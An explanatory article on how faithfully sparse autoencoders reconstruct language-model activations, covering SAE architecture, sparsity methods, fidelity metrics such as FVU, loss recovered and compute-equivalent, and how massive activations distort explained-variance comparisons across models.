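# How faithfully sparse autoencoders reconstruct language models as the models grow

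## What is a sparse autoencoder reconstruction?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes in a vector, a list of numbers that a language model computed while processing text, and approximates it by adding up a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, because many dictionary directions seem to match something a person can name. The approximation misses part of the vector, called the reconstruction error, so any explanation in terms of dictionary directions leaves out that part of the language model's activity.

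The target model is the language model under study. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a transformer with a single layer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million directions on GPT-4. It is hard to say whether the reconstruction error shrinks, persists or grows as target models get larger, because the measured error depends on what one measures, at which point in the model, and how many directions are allowed.

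### Inside the target model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, called its embedding, and pass that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

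Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each one adds its output to a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

so at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have written. The stream does no processing of its own, but all communication between layers passes through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

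An MLP expands its input into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. "MLP activations" are the neuron values in the middle of this operation, while the MLP output is the vector added to the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues reconstructed MLP activations, but most work on larger models has reconstructed the residual stream.

### Superposition

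Individual neurons in a language model are often hard to interpret. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

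Overlap sometimes destroys information, but little is lost when concepts rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that stores two concepts in a single number by adding 1 if the first is present and subtracting 1 if the second is. The concepts occur independently, with equal probability. A decoder that interprets +1 as the first concept and −1 as the second is wrong only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each concept appears 1% of the time, this decoder recovers about 99% of the variance of each. The best linear decoder recovers only half, however rare the concepts are. An SAE therefore relies on concepts being rare, which limits the information lost to overlap, and on a nonlinear step to recover them.

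The evidence that real language models work this way is indirect. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small trained networks but said it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. An SAE can only output sparse sums of fixed directions, so it must approximate badly or leave out any of the target model's activity that has another form.

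### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector x with d entries and computes one number for each of n latents, the SAE's own units:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, the b terms are learned offsets, and σ is an activation function that sets most of the n numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving number by that latent's direction and adds up the results:

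$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_i$$

The directions w_i are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix, and together they make up the dictionary. The number of latents, n, is the dictionary's width. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "latent" to distinguish the learned direction from the "feature", the concept that researchers hope the direction represents.

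Training leaves the target model untouched. Researchers run it on a large body of text, collect activations (4 to 16 billion tokens' worth for each Gemma Scope SAE) and adjust the SAE's weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) penalizes using many latents, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The loss does not include the target model's predictions, so training does not prioritize accuracy in the parts of x that later layers rely on most.

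The encoder is also weak at choosing directions. Finding the exact best small set of directions for a given vector is NP-hard, and the encoder makes only a single pass that takes little compute. Bricken and colleagues preferred this because they worried that a stronger search might find structure that the target model, whose own passes also take little compute, cannot access. As a result, a trained SAE may reconstruct a vector less well than its dictionary would permit.

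### Three ways to enforce sparsity

Ideally, the penalty would be the number of non-zero latents, written ‖z‖₀ and called L0. Gradient descent can't minimize this count directly, because lowering a latent from 2.0 to 1.9 doesn't change it.

The original recipe therefore penalises the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm) and uses a ReLU activation function, which turns negative numbers into zeros and leaves positive ones unchanged. It also needs a constraint on the decoder, usually that every direction w_i has length one. Without this constraint, as Barez and colleagues point out, training could lower the penalty by making the latents smaller and the directions longer, without changing the output or the number of active latents.

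L1 has a side effect known as shrinkage. Suppose x lies exactly along one dictionary direction with strength a, and only that latent is active, with value z. The loss is then

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

and it is lowest at z = a − λ/2, not at z = a. With λ = 1, a true strength of 4 comes out as 3.5. The SAE has found the right direction and still understates it, because the last half unit of accuracy costs more in penalty than it saves in error. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the problem to the encoder's double role. It has to detect which latents are active, where a sparsity penalty is necessary, and to estimate how strongly, where the penalty only adds bias. When they took a finished L1-trained SAE, froze its directions and corrected only the strengths, the reconstruction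 improved a little but stayed well short of an SAE trained with the two roles separated. The L1 penalty had evidently also led to worse directions.

TopK SAEs drop the L1 penalty and train on squared error alone. The encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so k controls sparsity directly and there is no λ to tune. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by freezing the choice of active latents and re-optimising their values. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs, as expected if the L1 penalty had pushed them down, but not in TopK SAEs. The drawback of TopK is that it uses the same number of latents for a simple token as for a complicated one.

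JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) motivates this with a latent whose input is high when its concept is present and low, but not reliably negative, when the concept is absent. A plain ReLU lets the low values through as false positives. Lowering the offset enough to remove them also lowers every genuine value, whereas a threshold removes them without changing the genuine values. JumpReLU SAEs train directly on the L0 count. The count has no usable slope on any single example, but its average over many examples does, and the training procedure estimates that slope from inputs close to the threshold.

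If the encoder's four inputs to σ are 3.0, 0.9, 0.4 and −1.2, ReLU keeps 3.0, 0.9 and 0.4. TopK with k = 1 keeps only 3.0. JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 keeps 3.0 and 0.9. On another token, it might keep one value or all four.

### Measuring what is lost

Sparsity is the easy quantity to report: the average L0 over many tokens, or simply k for a TopK SAE. For fidelity, the most common figure computed from the activations alone is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

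$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

The sums run over a sample of tokens, and x̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the mean. Explained variance is 1 − FVU.

For example, the two-dimensional activations (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 4) might have reconstructions (3.5, 0), (0, 1.5) and (2, 3). The squared errors are 0.25, 0.25 and 1, for a total of 1.5. The mean activation is (2, 2), and the squared distances from it are 8, 4 and 4, for a total of 16. FVU is therefore 1.5 / 16, or 0.094, and explained variance is 90.6%. In the first two reconstructions, the only error is the half unit of shrinkage worked out above.

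Researchers prepare x in different ways before applying the formula, and this alone can make FVU figures differ between papers. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation vector to length one before computing errors, so each token counts about equally. Without that step, tokens with unusually long vectors weigh more in both sums.

FVU also treats all directions in activation space alike, and the target model does not. A test of the consequences is to run the target model with its activations at one point replaced by x̂, which researchers call splicing, and to see how much worse it predicts. The standard measure of prediction is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next). The added loss is the difference:

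$$\text{added loss} = \text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}$$

When loss is measured with natural logarithms, an added loss of 0.1 means that the spliced model gives the correct token about 10% less probability, on geometric average. Two other measures, loss recovered and compute-equivalent, help readers judge whether an added loss is large.

### Sparsity against fidelity

All of these fidelity figures improve if the SAE may use more latents. The best combination of eleven directions is never worse than the best combination of ten, since the eleventh can have strength zero. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k, the number of latents used, approaches the dimension of the activations, where almost any set of directions would reconstruct them well.

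Width works the same way, as the three activations from the worked example show. If the dictionary has only two directions, one along each axis, with no offset and one active latent allowed per token, the SAE reconstructs (4, 0) and (0, 2) exactly but reconstructs (2, 4) as (0, 4), for an FVU of 4/16, or 0.25. Allowing two active latents reduces the FVU to zero. Keeping the limit of one and adding a third direction pointing at (2, 4) also reduces it to zero, but the dictionary is then a lookup table with one entry per data point. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 that reconstructs everything perfectly and is "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

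Trained SAEs follow this rule less neatly than ideal ones. Raising k well beyond its training value in a TopK SAE makes the squared error substantially worse, because the SAE was not trained to use the extra latents. In their Gated SAE experiments, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found a few places in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B where fidelity did not rise steadily with L0, which they attributed to difficulties in training.

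To compare SAEs fairly, researchers fix the width, train SAEs at several sparsity levels, and plot fidelity against L0. One SAE is better than another if it has higher fidelity at the same L0. Readers can't judge a figure like "90% of variance explained" without the width and L0, because it could describe a good dictionary at L0 = 20 or a poor one at L0 = 500.

### Why location matters

The figure should also be reported with the part of the model the SAE was trained on. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Gemma 2. They found that FVU was roughly comparable across the three, but added loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because the residual stream is a running sum, and one MLP's output is usually a small fraction of it. Even a large error in that output is therefore a small error in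 what later layers receive, while an error in the stream itself reaches all of them at full size.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the residual stream vector has length 100, one MLP's output has length 10, and an SAE's error at either place is 30% of the vector's length. Both SAEs then have an FVU of about 0.09, if the mean is near zero. But the MLP error displaces the stream by 3 units, while the residual stream error displaces it by 30, a hundredfold difference in squared terms.

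Setting a component's output to zero gives a sense of how much the model's loss depends on it. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Gemma-7B had a loss of 2.54 on their test text. Zeroing the MLP output at layer 20 raised the loss to 2.69, so an SAE that output only zeros there would add just 0.15. At the same layer, zeroing the attention output raised the loss to 2.57, and zeroing the residual stream raised it to 19.59.

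The pattern has exceptions, such as layer 27 of the same model, where zeroing the MLP output gave a loss of 26.11, far worse than the 12.45 from zeroing the whole residual stream. Reports of fidelity therefore need to include the layer as well as the location within it, such as "MLP output."

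## How should lost performance be measured?

Gao and colleagues report two figures for how well GPT-4 still predicts text when reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary replace its residual stream at one layer. The dictionary recovers 98.2% of the performance that GPT-4 loses when the same activations are set to zero. GPT-4 with the reconstructions also predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Both figures describe the same measured loss, but it looks tiny in the first and large in the second because the first uses a broken model as the baseline and the second uses working models trained with less compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the second figure and put the first in a footnote.

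Both measures rank two dictionaries in the same order when the target model, layer and test text are the same, because a lower spliced loss improves both. The choice of measure matters when researchers compare layers or target models of different sizes.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

Loss recovered places the spliced model on a scale between the intact model and an ablated one, in which something uninformative replaces the activations:

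$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

The score is 1 if splicing in the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it raises the loss as much as ablation does. Zero ablation replaces the activation with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the average activation over some body of text.

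The main text of Gao and colleagues' paper doesn't give GPT-4's losses, so the numbers here are assumed. If the intact model has a loss of 2.0 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) and the zero-ablated model has a loss of 12.0, the gap is 10 nats. Recovering 98.2% of that gap leaves an added loss of 0.18 nats, which means the spliced model gives the correct token about 16% less probability, on geometric average. If the zero-ablated model's loss were 20.0 instead, recovering 98.2% would leave an added loss of 0.32 nats.

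Real zero-ablation losses vary at least this much. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list theirs in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a version of their Gated SAE paper. These four Gated SAEs come from their results:

| Location | L0 | Original loss | Zero-ablated loss | Added loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 13, residual stream | 31.8 | 2.54 | 30.36 | 0.106 | 99.6% |
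| Gemma-7B, layer 13, MLP output | 36.0 | 2.54 | 2.59 | 0.011 | 76.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 20, residual stream | 38.7 | 1.97 | 10.46 | 0.417 | 95.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 28, residual stream | 46.6 | 1.97 | 27.87 | 0.628 | 97.6% |

At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, the residual stream SAE adds ten times as much loss as the MLP SAE, yet scores 23 points higher. In the two Pythia rows, both for the residual stream, the layer 28 SAE also adds more loss than the layer 20 SAE but scores higher, because zeroing layer 28 raises the loss much more than zeroing layer 20.

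A loss of 30.36 is far worse than that of uniform guessing, which would be about 12.45 for Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 evidently makes the later layers give high probability to wrong tokens. With zero ablation as the baseline, a reconstruction that reduced Gemma-7B to uniform guessing would recover 64% of the loss, and one that left it at a loss of 5.0, nearly twice the original, would recover 91%. Gao and colleagues object to zero ablation in the residual stream because even a dictionary that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can score well.

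Mean ablation is a fairer baseline in one respect because, like FVU, it gives no credit to an SAE that always outputs the mean. Such a useless SAE would have a loss recovered of exactly 0 under mean ablation, but it can score well under zero ablation. Suppose mean ablation in the assumed example gives a loss of 7.0. Always outputting the mean would then recover 50% against the zero baseline. The dictionary that scored 98.2% against that baseline would score 96.4% against the mean baseline, with the same added loss of 0.18.

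In an extreme case, one of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' L1-trained SAEs for the attention output at layer 27 of Gemma-7B recovered 121% of the loss, meaning that the model predicted the test text better with the SAE spliced in than without it. The SAE's average L0 rounds to 0.0, so it output little beyond its constant offset. The researchers traced the improvement to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's pretraining data, and found that replacing this attention output with its mean lowered the loss. Using mean ablation as the baseline wouldn't fix the score here, because the ablated loss is below the original and makes the denominator negative. Mean ablation also requires choosing which text to average over, whereas zero ablation is the same for everyone and keeps new results comparable with those of Bricken and colleagues.

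### From added loss to compute

The compute-equivalent does away with ablation. It relies instead on a pretraining scaling law, a curve that researchers fit to the losses of a family of language models trained with different amounts of compute. In the simplest form, loss falls as a power of compute C:

$$L(C) = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Let the target model have loss L after training with compute C, and let splicing add Δ. A model with compute C′ matches the spliced one if its loss is L + Δ. Dividing one loss by the other removes the constant a:

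$$\frac{L + \Delta}{L} = \left(\frac{C'}{C}\right)^{-\alpha} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L}{L + \Delta}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With the assumed loss of 2.0, an added loss of 0.18 and an exponent α of 0.05, the ratio is (2.0/2.18)²⁰, or about 18%. The spliced model's loss is only 9% higher, but at this exponent loss falls so slowly with compute that a 9% difference corresponds to more than a fivefold difference in compute. So a dictionary can recover 98.2% of the loss and still leave the spliced model performing like one trained with less than a fifth of the compute.

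The answer depends heavily on the inputs. For the same added loss of 0.18, the compute-equivalent would be:

| Original loss | α = 0.04 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| 2.0 | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| 3.0 | 23% | 31% | 38% |

Calculating the added loss from a loss-recovered score also requires the zero-ablation loss. With an original loss of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.05, the two figures for GPT-4 agree exactly if zero ablation gives a loss of about 15.6. That is well within the range for Pythia and Gemma, so the two figures are plausible together. Many other combinations would fit equally well, so we can't determine how much loss the dictionary added from the two percentages alone.

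The shape of the curve is a further assumption. Scaling laws often include a constant E for the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and the formula then applies to the part above it:

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L - E}{L + \Delta - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Fits of this kind have larger exponents. If we again assume values, this time 1.5 for E and 0.15 for α, adding 0.18 to a loss of 2.0 leaves 13% of the compute instead of 18%.

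### What happens to each yardstick as target models grow

Larger target models have lower losses, and this alone pulls the yardsticks apart. Suppose that dictionaries for three successively larger models all add exactly 0.1 nats, that zero ablation always gives a loss of 12.0, and that α stays at 0.05:

| Original loss | Added loss | Loss recovered | Compute-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.1 | 98.9% | 52% |
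| 2.0 | 0.1 | 99.0% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 99.0% | 28% |

By added loss, nothing has changed. Loss recovered has edged upwards, and the compute-equivalent has nearly halved. For small errors, the reason is visible in an approximation:

$$\ln\frac{C'}{C} \approx -\frac{\Delta}{\alpha L}$$

The product αL is the slope of the scaling curve, or how much the loss changes per unit change in log compute. As L falls, the curve flattens, so the same added loss corresponds to a larger change in log compute. To keep the compute-equivalent constant, added loss would have to shrink in proportion to the original loss L. If the scaling law includes a constant E, added loss would have to shrink in proportion to L − E, which is more demanding. For example, if E is 1.0, moving from a loss of 3.0 to 1.5 requires a fourfold reduction in added loss, compared with twofold without E.

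A larger model can still perform better than a smaller one after splicing, even if its share of compute is lower. In the table, the largest model has a loss of 1.6 after splicing, against 3.1 for the smallest. At an exponent of 0.05, it also took about a million times as much compute to train, so 28% of its compute is still far more than the smallest model used. The falling share means that the dictionary fails to capture more of the improvement that came from the extra compute.

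If loss follows a pure power law with a fixed exponent, models should be compared by the ratio of added loss to original loss. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, reports this ratio for TopK SAEs with k = 32 in the middle layers of two Pythia models. After 10 million tokens of SAE training, splicing in the SAE raised the loss by 26.9% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 28.6% in the 410-million-parameter one. After 100 million tokens, the increases were 10.2% and 8.0%, so the larger model now fared better. If both models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.05, their losses after splicing at 100 million tokens would match those of models trained with 14% and 21% of the original compute, respectively. With only one training run per condition, this is weak evidence about the effect of model size, but it does show that undertraining the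 SAEs can reverse a comparison even when the measure is sensible.

### Effective compute, added loss or KL divergence

Gao and colleagues argue for the compute-equivalent, which other researchers often call effective compute, because raw losses are hard to interpret in absolute terms. The compute-equivalent also accounts for the difficulty of improving a model that is already good. At an exponent of 0.05, a rise in loss from 4.5 to 5.0 leaves the equivalent of 12% of the compute, while a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 leaves 0.3%, even though the added loss is 0.5 in both cases.

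The main practical objection is that the conversion needs a family of smaller models. Gao and colleagues had one, a series of models of increasing size with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Someone who studies a single open model usually doesn't, and using a curve from another family is risky because losses on different texts or with different tokenizers aren't comparable. Even with a complete family, "a tenth of the compute" can be ambiguous. The Pythia models differ in size but were all trained on the same number of tokens, so the phrase could mean a smaller model or the same model stopped early, and the two may have different losses. These difficulties make the measure harder to use, but they don't make loss recovered more informative.

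A more basic problem is that even a poor dictionary can score well at a location that matters little to the model. At an assumed exponent of 0.05, the Gemma-7B MLP dictionary in the first table has a compute-equivalent of 92%, against 44% for the residual stream dictionary at the same layer. The MLP dictionary does harm the model less, but a dictionary that output only zeros for that MLP would already score 70%. A compute-equivalent for an MLP or attention output should therefore be reported with the score for zeroing that output. This comparison matters much less in the residual stream, where zeroing is catastrophic.

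Plain added loss requires no baseline or scaling curve, and readers can convert it into either of the other measures if the paper also gives the original and ablated losses. But a figure like 0.1 nats is hard to interpret unless readers know the target model's loss and roughly how fast that loss falls with compute.

Added loss also depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the whole of the original prediction p with the spliced prediction q, averaged over positions in the text:

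$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. If real text followed the original model's probabilities exactly, average added loss and KL divergence would be equal, but they differ where the model is wrong. A splice that happens to correct a mistake lowers the loss but increases the divergence, because the prediction has changed. For the Gemma attention output that recovered 121%, added loss is negative even though splicing clearly altered the model's behaviour.

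Whether that alteration should count depends on the purpose. KL divergence is the better test if the aim is to account for everything the target model does, including its errors. If some of the fine detail in the model's predictions is noise not worth explaining, measuring loss on the actual next token is a reasonable way to filter it out. Gao and colleagues measured both and found that, at fixed sparsity, each follows a clean power law in squared error as dictionary width changes, so either would work for comparing dictionaries within one such series. Like added loss, however, KL divergence is hard to compare across model sizes, because the same divergence may correspond to more lost structure in a stronger model.

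### What recent papers report

In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues chose added loss as the primary fidelity metric for Gemma Scope and FVU as the secondary one, but noted that the field had no consensus on how to judge an SAE. Three papers from 2026 still differ in what they report. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Delisle and Tan report added loss, which they call "splice cost". *Tree SAE* (2026) reports the spliced model's cross-entropy and explained variance, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports both added loss and loss recovered against zero ablation.

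Loss recovered remains common partly because shared tools include it, such as Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs. *Aligned Training* (2026) follows the SAEBench protocol and reports loss recovered against zero ablation alongside explained variance. *C²R* (2026) uses SAEBench code to compute loss recovered and a score based on KL divergence. In its results, every method except one type of SAE maintains full recovery across the tested sparsity levels, so recovery does not distinguish most of them.

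Later papers mostly quote the compute-equivalent figure rather than use the measure. For example, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites the 10% figure for GPT-4 to show how much SAEs degrade a model, but measures that degradation as a gap in cross-entropy.

Percentages of loss recovered are especially misleading when researchers divide one by another. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, compares ordinary SAEs with compressed ones that store far fewer decoder values. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, the ordinary SAE recovers 98.3% of the loss relative to zero ablation, and the most compressed one recovers 82.8%. Mendoza-Smith describes this as retaining 84% of the ordinary SAE's recovery. But the unrecovered share rises from 1.7% to 17.2%, so the compressed SAE adds about ten times as much loss as the ordinary one.

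The ordinary SAE's score of 98.3% is slightly above that of the GPT-4 SAE, although its dictionary has 16,384 latents rather than 16 million. The ordinary SAE's reconstructions differ from the original activation vectors by an average of 49% of the vector's length.

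## Does high explained variance mean the content was captured?

Explained variance adds up squared errors over every direction in activation space, so a single direction with very high variance can determine almost the whole score. Many language models have such a direction. The dictionaries Delisle and Tan trained on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance but miss a third of the variance outside that direction.

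### Massive activations

A few entries of the residual stream vector are far larger than the rest on a small number of tokens, most often the first in a passage. Researchers call these massive activations. Early MLPs produce them, and they help to create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever the text is about. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so when no token has useful information for the head, its weight can go to a sink, where it has little effect.

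A few tokens with very long vectors can dominate the variance, because variance grows with the square of vector length. If one token in a hundred has a vector 50 times as long as the others, always pointing the same way, that direction accounts for about 96% of the variance.

The first principal component is the direction with the most variance, and w is its share of the total variance. In the middle layers of ten models, Delisle and Tan found that w ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. It also varies with depth. In Pythia-160M, w is 5% for the embeddings, 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 3, and it falls back to 6% after the final normalization. In untrained copies of the same model, it stays near 4 or 5% at every layer, so training produces the dominant direction.

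### Splitting the score in two

The reconstruction error can be divided into a part along the dominant direction and a part perpendicular to it. Squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up, so the total FVU is a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's dictionaries it accounts for less than 0.3% of the total squared error. Setting that term to zero gives

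$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

Suppose the dominant direction holds a share w = 0.97 of the variance, and the dictionary captures it fully but leaves 15% of the remaining variance unexplained. The total FVU is then 0.03 × 0.15 = 0.0045, so the reported explained variance is 99.55%. The 15% error on the remaining variance is 33 times the total FVU. A dictionary that captured only the dominant direction would still explain 97% of the variance. The real values for GPT-2 are close to these. In GPT-2, w is 96.9%, explained variance is 99.56%, and the dictionary misses 14.1% of the remaining variance.

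Delisle and Tan call the variance outside the dominant direction "content", but the dominant direction also matters to the target model. When they replaced each activation's value along it with the overall average, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. When they instead used a separate average for each token position, Llama's loss returned to 2.60. So almost everything Llama needs from this direction depends on position alone, and reproducing it should count for little when judging a dictionary. This argument is weaker for Qwen, whose loss was still 4.44 with the position averages.

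### Training without the dominant direction

In the Qwen-2.5-7B dictionaries, the dominant direction holds 99.89% of the variance (w), so the total FVU understates the FVU outside that direction by a factor of about 890. The total FVU is 0.037%, which corresponds to 33.0% outside the dominant direction.

Delisle and Tan propose a fix they call bypass. They estimate the dominant direction from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what remains. When they splice the reconstruction into the target model, they add the exact component back, so the attention sinks keep working.

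For Qwen, bypass reduced the unexplained share of the rest from 33.0% to 21.8% and the added loss from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, while the headline explained variance rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%. The improvement seems to come from freed capacity. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the standard SAE's 64 active latents point partly along the dominant direction, which leaves almost none for anything else. On ordinary tokens, about 27 of the 64 do so in Qwen, compared with 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B.

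Bypass also gives the reconstruction one extra number per token, but that explains little of Qwen's gain. Qwen retained 99.4% of the improvement with 63 latents instead of 64, which kept the total equal.

In the eight other models with this comparison, bypassing the dominant direction reduced the error outside it by only 0.8% to 4.9% and left 11% to 28% of the variance there unexplained. So for most models, removing the direction changes what the score measures much more than it changes the dictionary's quality.

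The dictionaries were small, with only four latents per activation dimension (3,072 latents for GPT-2 and 14,336 for Qwen-2.5-7B). The researchers trained them on 5 million tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, whereas each Gemma Scope SAE was trained on at least 800 times as many tokens. A larger and better-trained dictionary would probably miss less than 33% in Qwen. For GPT-2, doubling the width in a separate run lowered the error outside the dominant direction from 14.9% to 13.1%. The researchers also cut each text entry at 128 tokens, which makes first tokens unusually common and raises w. None of this affects the formula, because it is arithmetic and applies to any dictionary that reconstructs the dominant direction well.

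### Why this spoils comparisons between models

The factor 1/(1 − w) would do little harm if it were the same everywhere, but it ranges from about 3 to about 890 in Delisle and Tan's results:

| Target model | Share of dominant direction (w) | Explained variance | Unexplained share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
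| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% |

The Qwen dictionary ranks first of the five on explained variance but last when the dominant direction is excluded, while the Gemma dictionary moves from a clear last to second. If w rose with model size within a family, explained variance would improve with size even if the dictionaries captured no more of the variance outside that direction.

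Leaving out the first token solves the problem only in some models. It lowers w from 96.7% to 3.9% in GPT-2 and from 96.6% to 2.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. But w only falls from 95.7% to 91.6% in Pythia-1.4B and barely changes in Qwen-2.5-7B, because massive activations also occur at later positions.

w also depends on the special token that some tokenizers put at the start of a text. Llama normally has one, and leaving out the first position removes it. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without the token, w was still 91.3% after they left out the first position. For Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, w fell from 76.5% to 8.8% when they didn't add the token. No single exclusion rule makes w comparable across all model families.

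Normalization can change the figure for a fixed dictionary. For one of Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction is 1.03 times the total error when measured on the rescaled activations the dictionary was trained on, and 10.9 times when measured in the original units.

Some papers also calculate explained variance without subtracting the mean activation. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports the share of the activations' squared length that the reconstruction recovers and, as is customary, calls it explained variance. If the squared length of the mean activation equaled the variance around it, a score of 90% by this definition would be 80% with the mean subtracted.

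### Released dictionaries

Published dictionaries have less of this problem, mostly because their makers normalize activations or leave out special tokens. Delisle and Tan tested several releases and found median ratios between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope (a similar release for Llama-3.1-8B) and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. The ratio can be higher in individual layers, such as layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, where it is 1.56.

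The median ratio is about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, Google's later release for the Gemma 3 models, although the test covered only the 1-billion-parameter model. One of its dictionaries for layer 13 has an FVU of 12.4% in total and 27.4% outside the dominant direction. This correction is large, but much smaller than the 890-fold correction for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Explained variance can depend heavily on a small fraction of tokens. Qwen Scope, a release of sparse autoencoders for Qwen models, was trained without activations that had extreme norms. Delisle and Tan found that its layer 30 autoencoder for Qwen3-8B explained 92.6% of the variance across all tokens, but 71.6% when they left out the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms.

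At layer 7, the same exclusion raised the score instead of lowering it. On all tokens, the dictionary did slightly worse than always predicting the mean, but without the longest 0.8% it explained 76% of the variance. Whether outliers raise or lower the score depends on how well the dictionary reconstructs them. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports poorly reconstructed outliers at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, where fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. It therefore excludes tokens whose squared length is more than 20 times the median.

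Excluding outliers is reasonable if the paper states it, but the result depends on the cutoff. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, a cutoff of 5 times the median length removed the outliers, while a cutoff of 20 times removed nothing and left the score at 92.6%.

### Position and test text

The length of the test passages can change the score too. Delisle and Tan evaluated one released Pythia-160M dictionary on text cut into passages of different lengths:

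| Passage length in tokens | Share of dominant direction (w) | Explained variance | Unexplained share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 97.6% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 93.7% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 88.1% | 17.8% |

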